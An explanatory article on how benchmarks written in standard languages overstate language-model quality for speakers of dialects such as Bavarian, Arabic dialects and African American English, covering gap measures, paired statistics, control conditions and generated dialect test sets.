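# Why benchmarks built mainly on standard written language can overstate language-model quality for spoken dialects

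## Standard languages, dialects and what a benchmark score claims

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to answer questions, translate or hold a conversation. Developers and buyers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Most benchmarks use a standard language, the form that schools teach and newspapers print, such as Standard German or Modern Standard Arabic. Many users speak something else at home, and increasingly type it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that more than 40 percent of Germany's population speaks a regional dialect. If a model answers questions well in the standard language but badly in dialect, its benchmark score overstates how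 well it serves dialect speakers.

### Varieties, standards and dialects

Linguists use the word *variety* for any form of a language with its own sounds, words and grammar, whether it counts as a language or a dialect. That distinction depends more on politics than on grammar. Swedish and Norwegian are called separate languages although their speakers generally understand each other, while the different kinds of Chinese are commonly called dialects of one language although their speakers often cannot understand each other. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a variety more strictly, as a population of texts, including conversations, distinguished by who produced them, in what situation and in what period. Varieties defined by who produced them are dialects, and those defined by situation are registers, such as the language of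 telephone calls or legal contracts.

A *standard variety* has a fixed spelling and grammar, which schools, the press and most benchmarks follow. A *dialect* belongs to a region or a social group, is mostly spoken, and often has no fixed spelling. Some scholars use the word only for regional forms, but the survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) also uses it for national and social varieties. This wider sense includes African American English (AAE), which belongs to a social group more than to a place, and which researchers usually compare with Standard American English (SAE).

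Dialects differ from the standard language by following their own rules, so these differences are not mistakes. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognize AAE, the variety that many of its African American students spoke, and to take account of it in teaching Standard English. After a public dispute, the Linguistic Society of America responded with its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which describes AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (Krückl, Blaschke and Plank, 2025) lists several Bavarian rules that matter for commands to a digital assistant: a person's name usually takes a definite article, the family name generally comes before the given name, and "remind me to do X" often takes a noun-like infinitive that Standard German lacks.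 When a model misreads a Bavarian sentence, the error is therefore the model's.

Two questions about the weather illustrate the differences. *BERTwich* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2023) takes them from xSID, a set of commands for digital assistants translated into many languages and into South Tyrolean, a Bavarian dialect of northern Italy.

| Variety | "Will it be sunny today?" | "Is it cloudy today?" |
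|---|---|---|
| Standard German | Wird es heute sonnig sein? | Ist es heute bewölkt? |
| South Tyrolean | Wearts heint sunnig? | Is heint bewölkt? |
| Swiss German | Schynt hüt d'Sunne? | Isch hüt bewöukt? |

In the cloudy question, the Swiss German version drops *es* ("it") but otherwise keeps the standard words and spells them as they sound, so *ist* becomes *isch* and *heute* becomes *hüt*. South Tyrolean has a different word for "today", *heint*. In the sunny question, the differences go beyond spelling. South Tyrolean fuses the verb and pronoun of *wird es* into *wearts* and drops the final verb *sein* ("be"). Swiss German uses a different construction, literally "Shines today the sun?".

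That last difference is only partly a matter of dialect. A speaker of Standard German could also ask *Scheint heute die Sonne?*, and the translators of xSID worked from the English without consulting one another's versions. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, make the same point about their own Bavarian and German sentences, and judge that pronunciation, with the spelling that reflects it, separates the varieties more than grammar or vocabulary does. Test questions like these, which have the same meaning and correct answer in two or more varieties, are called *parallel items*. They allow a fair comparison between varieties, though their wording always reflects the translator's preferences as well as the dialect.

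### Diglossia

In some societies, people use the standard language in some situations and a dialect in others. Ferguson (1959), in *Diglossia*, gave this arrangement its English name and described it using four cases: Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole. Each community has a "high" variety for sermons, university lectures, news broadcasts and newspaper editorials, and a "low" variety for conversations with family and friends, folk tales and radio soap operas. Their uses hardly overlap. People read the newspaper aloud in the high variety and then discuss it in the low one. Someone who uses the high variety while shopping sounds ridiculous, as does an outsider who gives a formal speech in the low variety.

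Children learn the low variety (L) from their parents and the high variety (H) mainly at school, as a set of rules. Ferguson wrote that the speaker is "at home in L to a degree he almost never achieves ...". Yet H has more prestige. An Arabic speaker may say, in dialect, that somebody "doesn't know Arabic", meaning that the person speaks the dialect fluently but never mastered H.

For Arabic today, the high variety is Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). *Morphosyntactic Tagging with Pre-trained Language Models for Arabic and its Dialects* (2021) describes it as the language of official media, documents, news and education, while the dialects have no official status. MSA and the dialects differ considerably. In *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) print a multiple-choice question about whether people's traits change with age in MSA and five dialects. In the answer option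 "only for women", the word for women is *nisa* in the MSA and Emirati versions, *sittat* in the Egyptian, *harim* in the Saudi, *niswan* in the Syrian and *ayalat* in the Moroccan. The models they tested do not separate these varieties in their language support, which counts MSA and all the dialects as Arabic.

Ferguson's original definition of diglossia requires that no section of the community use the high variety for ordinary conversation. Arabic meets that condition, but Germany and the United States do not, since many Germans and Americans speak something close to the standard at home. A score in SAE therefore measures how well a model handles the everyday language of some users but not others, while a score in MSA measures how well it handles a variety that people need for reading the news or writing an official letter, but not for everyday conversation.

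### Writing without a fixed spelling

Spelling becomes fixed when schools teach it and publishers enforce it, and both use the standard language. Ferguson found "no settled orthography" for the low variety in any of his four cases. He also listed personal letters among the uses of the high variety. Phones and social media have weakened the habit of using the high variety for personal writing. Arabic speakers increasingly post in dialect, and speakers of Bavarian and Swiss German write their dialects mainly in informal settings.

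People writing in Arabic dialects have to improvise spellings. They can write what they hear or stay close to the standard spelling they learned at school. *The Arabic Generality Score* (2025) gives the example of the word for "heart", which is *qalb* in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). People in Beirut replace the *q* with a catch in the throat, and a writer there can either spell that sound or keep the letter for *q*, as in MSA. A word that involves several such choices can be spelled in many ways. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) reprints a list of more than 20 spellings of a single Egyptian word meaning "he does not say it", which Habash and others found through a Google search in 2017. According to *A Large Scale Corpus of Gulf Arabic* (2016), individual writers are often inconsistent in their own spelling, and some use Latin letters instead of Arabic ones.

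Written Bavarian also varies from person to person. Three translators of the command "Delete all alarms" wrote "alarms" as *wecka*, *Wegga* and *Wecker*, and used three different verbs for "delete". The translator from Munich wrote most nouns in lowercase, although Standard German capitalizes them. Krückl and colleagues acknowledge that the test set he translated records the habits of one young speaker, and that others might prefer other spellings.

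For Arabic, researchers devised a common spelling convention, the Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic, which makes text easier for software to process but less like what people post. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* instead lets its writers use any spelling that readers understand and that is in consistent use in the dialect, unless it changes the meaning. For example, one word means "asked" with the hamza, a small sign, and "leaked" without it, so the wrong form counts as an error. Variable spelling also complicates the grading of speech recognition, because the usual measure, word error rate, counts words that differ from a single reference transcript.

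### What people take a score to mean

A benchmark consists of test items, reference answers and a scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions the rule is usually accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. The benchmark of Altakrori and colleagues has 3,135 questions in each variety, so an accuracy of 80 percent would mean 2,508 correct answers, and any conclusion beyond that count is an inference.

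Benchmark items tend to come from sources written in the standard language. School and professional exams are attractive because experts have already settled the right answers, and ArabicMMLU, a widely used test in Modern Standard Arabic, draws on real exams from around the Arab world. Other benchmarks start as English question sets and are translated into other languages, normally into the standard variety of each. Textbooks, news and edited web pages are also attractive because they are plentiful and their spelling is uniform enough for a program to compare one text with another. Dialects have little material of this kind. Even in *DIALECTBENCH* (2024), a collection built specifically for dialects and closely related languages, the varieties of the Italian regions Marche and Molise have data for only one of ten tasks.

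Test items are a sample, and a sample supports conclusions about the population it comes from. Grieve and colleagues argue that a model's training texts represent some variety of a language, whether or not anyone has specified which, and may represent the intended one poorly. The same applies to test items. A score on exam questions in Modern Standard Arabic supports conclusions about a model's performance on such questions. Using that score to predict the quality an Egyptian will get when she types a question in Egyptian Arabic assumes that the change of variety makes no difference. Usually nobody states this assumption, and a test without dialect items cannot check it.

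When the assumption fails, it can cause two separate errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that model A answers 90 percent of questions correctly in the standard variety and 60 percent in a dialect, while model B scores 85 and 75. A model's *dialect gap* is the difference between its two scores, here 30 points for A and 10 for B. A company that wants an assistant for dialect speakers but sees only the standard scores will choose A and expect it to answer 90 percent of their questions correctly. Its first error is overestimating A, which will answer only 60 percent correctly. Its second is choosing A over B, which would answer 75 percent correctly.

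A benchmark can overstate quality for dialect speakers and still rank the models correctly. If every model scored 20 points lower on dialect, all the scores would be too high for dialect speakers, but the ranking would stay the same, and a buyer who knew the size of the gap could subtract it. When the gap differs from model to model, subtracting one number from every score doesn't help, because the ranking may change. Blaschke and colleagues found such a reversal between Standard German and Bavarian. Systems that work on text generally did best on Standard German, while systems that work directly on speech generally did best on Bavarian.

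### Worse service and prejudice

Both errors concern quality of service, meaning whether a dialect speaker gets as good an answer as anyone else. The best model that Krückl and colleagues trained, which is small by present standards, treated the South Tyrolean for "Delete all alarms" as a request to set an alarm. Prejudice in what models say about dialect speakers is a different harm, and it can affect people who never use the model. A model might answer a Bavarian's question perfectly and still rate her as uneducated, and a test that scores only whether answers are correct would not detect this.

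Bui and colleagues studied this second harm in ten models and seven German dialects. They presented each model with two writers, one of Standard German and one of a dialect, either by naming the variety each wrote in or by showing the same Wikipedia passage in both. The model then assigned adjectives to the writers or made a decision about them, such as which to send to a recruiter for psychiatrists and which to a recruiter for farmworkers. A bias score of 1 meant that every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 meant that there was no pattern. Each task produced 120 scores, from ten models, six traits and two ways of presenting the writers. Of these, 113 differed significantly from zero in the adjective task and 117 in the decision task. For the trait "uneducated", OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini reached 1.0 in the adjective task when it saw only the passages. Standard German with random errors produced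 a weaker bias than real dialect on every trait except friendliness, so the models were not just reacting to apparent misspellings. In a later study of English, described by Dalhousie News in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji had ten models judge prospective tenants, neighbors and roommates from sentences with the same meaning in four varieties, including AAE and Nigerian Pidgin. They found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

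## How an average over standard text overstates quality, and how to measure the gap

A benchmark score averages over questions, so it can differ from the average quality that a service's users get. The two match if everyone writes in the standard variety or if the model does equally well in every variety. Otherwise, the error depends on the share of users who write in dialect and how much worse the model performs for them.

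### From questions to users

Let w(v) be the share of users who use variety v, and S(v) the model's score in that variety. The quality that users get on average is the sum of w(v)S(v) over all varieties, whereas a standard-only test reports S(standard). Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 percent of users write in the standard, 30 percent in a northern dialect and 20 percent in a southern one, and that the model scores 90, 78 and 66. Then the average is

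0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 78 + 0.2 × 66 = 81.6

and the test overstates quality by 8.4 points. Weighting each dialect gap by its share of users gives the same result: 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 8.4. No user experiences this average error, however. For people who write in the standard the test is accurate, and for speakers of the southern dialect it is 24 points too high.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, applied this arithmetic worldwide. They call a language's share of speakers its demand, and the score divided by the best possible score its utility. Demand times utility, summed over all languages, ranges from 0, where nobody benefits from the technology, to 1, where everybody has a perfect version. They also applied the method within languages. In question answering, utility was about 10 percent lower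 for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya. It differed little among the Arabic dialects but was lower for all of them than for MSA. They warn that usefulness may not rise in proportion to the score. For example, a voice assistant that gets 66 percent of commands right fails on about one in three, and many people would stop using it.

Each variety's share is often harder to find than its score. A company could count the varieties in its own usage records, but these may undercount dialect speakers. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* that poor service can push dialect speakers into writing in the standard variety.

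Adding a few dialect questions to a large test hardly changes its average. MMLU, a widely used English test covering 57 subjects, has 14,042 questions. If a model scores 90 on them and a developer adds 100 questions in the southern dialect, on which it scores 66, the average falls to 89.8. Even if the model got all 100 wrong, the average would still be 89.4. The fall equals the gap between the two scores multiplied by the dialect's share of the questions. The average would reach 81.6 only if that share were 35%, matching the dialect's share of users, which would take about 7,600 dialect questions. Reporting the score on the 100 dialect questions separately would show the gap without the extra questions.

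### Gaps, ratios and averages

The dialect gap in points is S(standard) − S(dialect). The *relative gap*, which *DIALECTBENCH* uses, divides that difference by S(standard). In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) prefer the *ratio* S(dialect) / S(standard), which is 1 minus the relative gap and so contains the same information. The table applies these and three other measures to the model above and to an invented weak model that scores 50 in the standard, 48 in the northern dialect and 46 in the southern one.

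| Measure | Strong model (90, 78, 66) | Weak model (50, 48, 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in points, southern dialect | 24 | 4 |
| Relative gap, southern dialect | 27% | 8% |
| Ratio, southern dialect | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Worst variety's score | 66 | 46 |
| Average weighted by speakers | 81.6 | 48.6 |
| Average weighted equally by variety | 78 | 48 |

The weak model is better by the first three measures, although it gives every user worse answers. The same thing happens with real models. Lin and colleagues had speakers of AAE rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems from standard English. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 83.2 percent of the originals and 71.6 percent of the AAE versions, a relative gap of 14 percent. Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B solved 48.9 and 48.0 percent, a relative gap of 2 percent. A speaker of AAE would get far more correct answers from GPT-4o, even though the smaller gap makes Llama look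 fairer. Most of GPT-4o's loss came from 240 planning problems, of which it solved about 188 in standard English and 75 in AAE. Llama solved only 6 of them in standard English, so its score on them could hardly fall, and it solved 16 in AAE.

Mizumoto and colleagues prefer the ratio because a gap in points depends on how well the model does in the standard. But the ratio can make a large increase in errors look small when the model is strong. A fall from 95 to 85 percent accuracy gives a ratio of 0.89, and a fall from 50 to 40 percent gives 0.80, so the second looks worse. Yet the first fall triples the error rate, from 5 to 15 percent, while the second raises it by a fifth, from 50 to 60 percent. Both measures are valid, but the number of errors matters more if errors have serious consequences and users expect few of them.

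A model that is bad at every variety can't do well when judged by its score on the worst one. But this score doesn't reflect how many people speak that variety, and it is sensitive to chance when there are many varieties. Suppose a model's true score is 80 in each of 20 dialects, and each dialect is tested with its own random sample of 100 questions. Each measured score will typically be off by about 4 points, and the lowest of the 20 will usually be near 72 or 73. A reader might conclude that the model is particularly bad at one dialect, even though its true score is the same in all 20.

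The speaker-weighted average can hide poor results for small groups. If a dialect has 2 percent of users, a fall in its score from 66 to zero would lower the average by only 1.3 points. Giving every variety the same weight prevents this, but then the result depends on how the researchers divide up the language. If they split the southern dialect into four city dialects, each still scoring 66, the equal-weight average falls from 78 to 72, although the model works just as well for every user as before. This matters in practice because some datasets separate dialects by country and others by city.

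Blasi and colleagues make the choice of weights explicit by raising each language's number of speakers to a power τ. With τ = 1, the weights are proportional to the number of speakers, and with τ = 0, every language counts equally. In the invented example, the average is 81.6 with τ = 1, 79.8 with τ = 0.5 and 78 with τ = 0. The choice of τ also affects which improvements look most valuable. Setting τ = 1 favored work on Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which most technology already serves well, while an intermediate value gave higher priority to languages such as Amharic and Yoruba.

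*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) adds a measure of inequality modeled on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The measure is zero when every language has the same score, even a bad one, so it should be reported with an average, as should the ratio and the gap. A user choosing a model mainly needs its score in her own variety, while a researcher studying how a change of variety affects a model needs the gap and the two scores used to calculate it.

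### Correcting for guessing

Multiple-choice tests make relative gaps look smaller because random guessing gets some answers right, 25 percent on questions with four options. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score S is k + (1 − k)/4. Replacing 1/4 with b, the score from guessing, and solving for k gives the usual correction, (S − b)/(1 − b). *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this correction to compare tests with different numbers of options, and Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes the same rescaling for the company's public ranking of models.

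The correction turns a score of 90 into 86.7 and a score of 66 into 54.7. The relative gap, which is the drop from standard to dialect as a share of the standard score, rises from 24/90, or 27 percent, to 32/86.7, or 37 percent. The weak model's relative gap rises from 8 to 16 percent, so the correction removes only part of its unearned advantage. When a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, the correction has to use each question's own chance level. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, does this.

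A model that can rule out two of the four options will be right half the time without knowing the answer, and the formula counts part of that as knowledge because it is based on uniform guessing among all four. The corrected relative gap also becomes unstable when the standard score is barely above chance. A fall from 30 to 28 percent is a relative gap of 7 percent before the correction and 40 percent after it, even though the two-point difference may be only noise.

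### Why parallel items need paired statistics

Deciding whether a gap is noise requires more than the two scores. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in the standard and in a dialect, with these invented results:

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Right in standard | 680 | 120 |
| Wrong in standard | 80 | 120 |

The model scores 80 percent in the standard and 76 percent in the dialect, a gap of 4 points or 40 questions. This gap is the net result of 200 changed answers, 120 for the worse and 80 for the better. McNemar's test uses only these 200. If the variety made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (120 − 80)² / 200 = 8. Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, and values of 8 or more about 0.5 percent of the time,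 so this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The same gap of 4 points can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on how many answers changed. If 40 answers had changed, all for the worse, the statistic would be 40. If 270 had changed for the worse and 230 for the better, it would be 3.2, too low to rule out chance.

The two scores come from the same questions, but they are often mistakenly compared as if they came from different ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why this loses precision when comparing two models, and the same argument applies to one model tested in two varieties. Some questions are hard in any variety, and their difficulty affects both scores. The variance of the difference between the scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. An unpaired test ignores the covariance and so overestimates the uncertainty. With 500 questions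 and the same proportions as above, McNemar's test, which is paired, gives a statistic of 4.0 and detects the gap, while the unpaired test misses it.

A model can also answer the same question differently each time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces it. On a programming benchmark of 164 problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference, but 2 to 4 points are enough with pairing and averaging. Lin and colleagues instead made the models choose their most likely answer every time, which makes a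 run easier to repeat. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise, because it can turn a slight preference for one answer into a fixed choice. The noise then comes from the choice of questions, and averaging repeated answers doesn't reduce it.

Changed answers also explain how a model can score the same in standard English and a dialect yet lose many of its correct answers. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to apply documented grammatical rules of six English dialects to test questions. Google's small model Gemma 2B scored 34.1 percent on MMLU in both standard and Singaporean English. Yet of the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, it got 21.6 percent wrong in Singaporean English. The model lost roughly 855 correct answers and gained about as many on questions it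 had previously got wrong, which is not surprising for a model scoring so close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Pan and colleagues emphasize the second kind of figure because it shows a model failing in dialect on questions it can answer in the standard. But it counts losses but not gains, so any instability in the answers produces a loss, even if the dialect has no effect. Repeating the standard questions could also produce a loss. The figure is useful for measuring how often dialect speakers would lose a correct answer, but only when compared with the same figure for repeated or reworded standard questions.

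Pairing also requires that both scores cover the same questions. The Chicano English rules changed only 6,772 of the MMLU questions. GPT-4o mini scored 65.4 percent on these, and Pan and colleagues compare this with 71.5 percent on 11,672 questions in standard English, a gap of 6.1 points. Their other figures show that this overstates the gap. The model kept 95.2 percent of its correct answers when the questions changed to Chicano English. Its standard English score on the 6,772 questions was therefore at most 65.4 / 0.952, or about 68.7 percent. This means the gap on identical questions was at most 3.3 points, and the rest of the 6.1 points comes from comparing different questions.

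Six dialect versions of the same question are not six independent pieces of evidence. Miller's example is MGSM, a mathematics test of 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations gave 1.62. Testing many models also produces false positives, since about one in 20 comparisons will pass the usual threshold by chance. Lin and colleagues used McNemar's test with a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons, and the drop in performance on AAE was still significant for every model except Llama-3-8B.

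Small tests can miss real gaps. With 300 question pairs and a fifth of the answers changing, a gap has to reach about 5 points before McNemar's test detects it. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) repeated the comparison on a modified version of the same problems, with about 300 samples per condition and newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every model family still did worse in AAE. A test that size gives good evidence of large gaps, but a small gap in any one model could be chance.

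### Controls for a claimed gap

A significant gap shows that the model performs differently on the two sets of questions, but dialect may not be the reason, because a dialect version usually differs from the original in other ways too.

A dialect version of a benchmark question also changes its wording, which can lower a model's score by itself. The model may have seen the published question in training, and any rewording removes that advantage. To measure this effect, testers can paraphrase the question in the standard language and test that version too. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of several languages, had a model rewrite each English question in English, then used the same instructions and scoring as for the translations. The model was told to reuse as little of the original wording as possible, because otherwise it would repeat the question almost word for word and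 the control would not measure the effect of rewording. If a standard paraphrase lowers the score by 3 points and the dialect version lowers it by 8, only the remaining 5 points can be attributed to dialect.

The wording of answer options can also affect the measured gap. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares English and Spanish versions of multiple-choice tests. The usual method scores each option by the probability the model assigns to its exact wording, which rewards familiar phrasing. The paper's alternative scores several paraphrases of each option and keeps the best score. On a set of school science questions, this reduced the gap between the languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points, whichever of three models wrote the paraphrases. Some gap remained, so phrasing explained only part of it.

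The standard version should also match the dialect version in formality. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a dataset of AAE tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in SAE. The workers were asked to correct punctuation, remove emoticons, spell out abbreviations and keep nearly all swear words, but many removed the swear words anyway. A model that responds worse to the originals might therefore be reacting to the swearing. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the AAE tweets with other people's ordinary tweets, which are likely to be about as informal.

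Adding spelling errors to standard text helps separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar text in general. Lin and colleagues added typos and other errors to their standard questions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions. The two larger of the three models tested still did worse on AAE than on the misspelled standard questions, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain their gap. In other settings, noise explains most of the effect. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, had models judge whether a passage supports a stereotype about one of two people or about neither. Informal spelling with fillers such as "lol" changed 10.6 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's judgments. Replacing the fillers with particles from other varieties of English, such as Singaporean "lah", raised this only to 12.0 percent. Without the "lol" version for comparison,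 a researcher might have attributed the whole 12 percent to dialect. A larger sample would not have cancelled the noise, because the noise changed "neither" to one of the two people much more often than the reverse.

The effects of dialect and typos can also compound each other. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in several English dialects and that typos widened the difference. To detect this, an evaluation needs standard and dialect versions of each prompt, each with and without typos. These controls help find the cause of a gap, but they don't reduce the harm to a Bavarian who gets a worse answer only because her spelling is unfamiliar to the model.

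The last control is to have people answer the questions. Pan and colleagues note that people might also struggle with some of their dialect questions, such as those where a double negative has two possible readings. If people score 95 on the standard version and 85 on the dialect version, up to 10 points of a model's gap may come from questions that became ambiguous or wrong in translation. The people tested should speak the dialect, since many other English speakers have difficulty understanding AAE.

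Human scores also show how much room a model has to improve. In *Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects like a Linguist?* (2026), a linguist had to use 80 short recordings to distinguish two groups of Swiss German dialects. The linguist found enough evidence to decide in 58 cases and was right in 81 percent of those, which gave an overall accuracy of 72.5 percent. The highest score among the automatic systems compared, on a balanced measure of accuracy, was 66.3 percent. That is almost 34 points below a perfect score but only about 6 below the linguist.

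## Dialect tests generated by rules or by language models

Pan and colleagues tested dialect versions of MMLU written by software rather than by speakers. This method takes little labor, since the same program can rewrite 14,000 questions. Each dialect question has a matching standard one, and the tester can add a single dialect feature to a sentence without changing anything else. But a program may also write sentences that no speaker would use, which tends to exaggerate the dialect gap. It may also leave out features that most speakers would use, which tends to hide part of the gap.

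### From a standard question to a dialect question

*Rule-based transformation* applies documented features of a dialect to standard text. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for 11 features of AAE that linguists had described across regions and generations. They applied the rules to GLUE, a collection of English tests that include judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The software first parses each sentence, labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on, and working out which words depend on which. Each rule then applies wherever the parse matches its pattern. The rule for possession, for instance, deletes an *'s* that marks an owner but not the *'s* in *it's*.

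The table shows five of these rules applied by hand to an invented question: "There are 12 eggs in Rosa's kitchen. She bakes a cake that needs 5 eggs. How many eggs are left?"

| Feature of AAE | Pattern in the parse | Text after the change |
|---|---|---|
| *It* in place of *there* | *there* as an empty subject | It's 12 eggs in Rosa's kitchen. |
| No possessive *'s* | a possessive ending | It's 12 eggs in Rosa kitchen. |
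| Same verb form for every person | a present-tense verb in *-s* | She bake a cake that need 5 eggs. |
| No relative pronoun | *who* or *that* opening a relative clause | She bake a cake need 5 eggs. |
| No *is* or *are* | a present-tense form of *be* | How many eggs left? |

The answer is still 7, so the test can keep its answer key. Only the fourth change is doubtful. Ziems and colleagues illustrate this feature with a sentence that begins "It's a whole lot of people" and omits the *who* that would follow, but their software drops the pronoun from relative clauses in general, which produces phrases like *a cake need 5 eggs* that are easy to misread.

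To check the rules, Ziems and colleagues had three AAE speakers from Atlanta judge each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. For each of the ten rules they judged, a majority accepted at least 91 percent of the changes. Unanimous approval was less common, at 85 percent for the missing possessive and 58 percent for the missing relative pronoun. The example question contains six changes, because the verb rule applies twice. If judgments of the changes were independent, a majority would accept all six about 77 percent of the time, and all three speakers would do so only about 15 percent of the time. The speakers disagreed less about grammar than about whether a sentence would sound awkward in a given social setting, which a parser has no information about.

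*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 189 features and 50 dialects of English. Its features come from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), in which professional linguists rate how common each of 235 grammatical features is in each variety. The software turns these ratings into probabilities. An obligatory feature appears wherever the sentence allows it, one that is neither pervasive nor rare appears 60 percent of the time, a rare one 30 percent, and an absent one never.

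Suppose eWAVE rated two of the five features in the table as obligatory and three as neither pervasive nor rare. The software would apply 3.8 of the five on average, and all five in 22 percent of cases. The percentages it assigns to the ratings are conventions and aren't based on counts of how often people use each feature. The software also decides on each feature separately, whereas speakers use many features in some situations and few in others.

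### How generated questions compare with speakers' versions

Multi-VALUE tested the realism of its rules on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. The software rewrote the questions, and dialect speakers corrected the changes they found ungrammatical. The rules changed 22 percent of the questions for Chicano English and 85 percent for Indian English. Of the changed questions, 83 percent of the Chicano English ones needed no correction, compared with only 66 percent of the Indian English ones, which had more dialect features per question. Yet annotators had approved every rule they checked at least 81 percent of the time, and most rules more than 95 percent of the time. Small errors accumulate when a sentence has many changes. If eight changes are each right 95 percent of the time, the whole sentence is right only 66 percent of the time.

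The errors made the dialect gap for Indian English look roughly a third larger. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 77.2 on the standard questions, 70.8 on the generated Indian English and 72.3 on the corrected version. Its gap was 6.4 points on the generated version and 4.9 on the corrected one. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the gaps were 5.7 and 4.1 points. For Chicano English, the generated and corrected versions gave nearly the same result, and the gap was under a point in both.

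Ziems and colleagues found a much larger gap for Singaporean English, where BERT's score fell from 77.2 to 61.5. The relative gap, as defined earlier, is 20 percent, but they report 25.4 percent because they divide by the dialect score. They had no corrected version of the Singaporean English test for comparison. Singaporean English has many obligatory features, so the software changes sentences heavily, and errors have more chances to accumulate than in Indian English.

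Generated tests can be more reliable for choosing between remedies than for measuring a gap. When Ziems and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of generated dialects, its Indian English score rose by 4.1 points on the generated questions and 2.7 on the corrected ones. The training helped on both, but it looked more effective on the generated questions, probably because the same rules had produced those questions and the training data.

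The earlier VALUE study found a small difference in the opposite direction. A version of RoBERTa trained on each task in standard English scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower on the speakers' AAE than on the generated AAE in all six tests compared. The speakers' sets are smaller and contain a different selection of questions, which could account for differences this small.

Both comparisons are better at revealing the software's wrong changes than the changes it failed to make, because the speakers started from its output. In the VALUE set for judging whether one sentence follows from another, speakers wrote 930 of the 4,419 items themselves and approved the software's version of the rest. The corrected Indian English questions mostly keep their standard vocabulary for the same reason. Multi-VALUE has no rules for vocabulary, because word choice rarely follows rules that a program could apply everywhere.

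VALUE does replace words, so it can be used to estimate what a grammar-only test misses. Ziems and colleagues used tweets to learn 1,988 pairs of standard and AAE words or spellings, such as *with* and *wit*. On film reviews, RoBERTa scored 94.6 in standard English, 93.2 after the grammatical changes and 92.4 after the word changes as well. A grammar-only test would therefore have detected 1.4 points of the 2.2-point drop. In a test of whether a sentence answers a question, it would have detected 0.8 points of a 1.4-point drop. In a test of sentence similarity, however, the word changes raised the score by 0.2. Some of the replacements are poor. For example, the list pairs *probably* with *def*, which usually means "definitely". A mistake like that can lower a score for reasons unrelated to AAE.

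### Letting a language model rewrite the question

A language model can change vocabulary, spelling and grammar together and take the context into account. For *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE for each of five dialects: AAE and Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. The model then rewrote questions from 12 tests of language understanding, programming, mathematics and logic. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 translations for meaning, fluency and level of formality, and the average scores were at least 6.02 out of 7. Gupta and colleagues compared five models in the preprint and seven in the published version.

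Most of the gaps were moderate. GPT-4o answered 91.8 percent of yes/no questions correctly in standard English and 88.3 percent in African American English (AAE). The size of the gap sometimes depended on how the model answered. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 89.5 percent in standard English to 60.9 percent in AAE when it answered directly, but only from 90.3 to 84.1 percent when it reasoned step by step.

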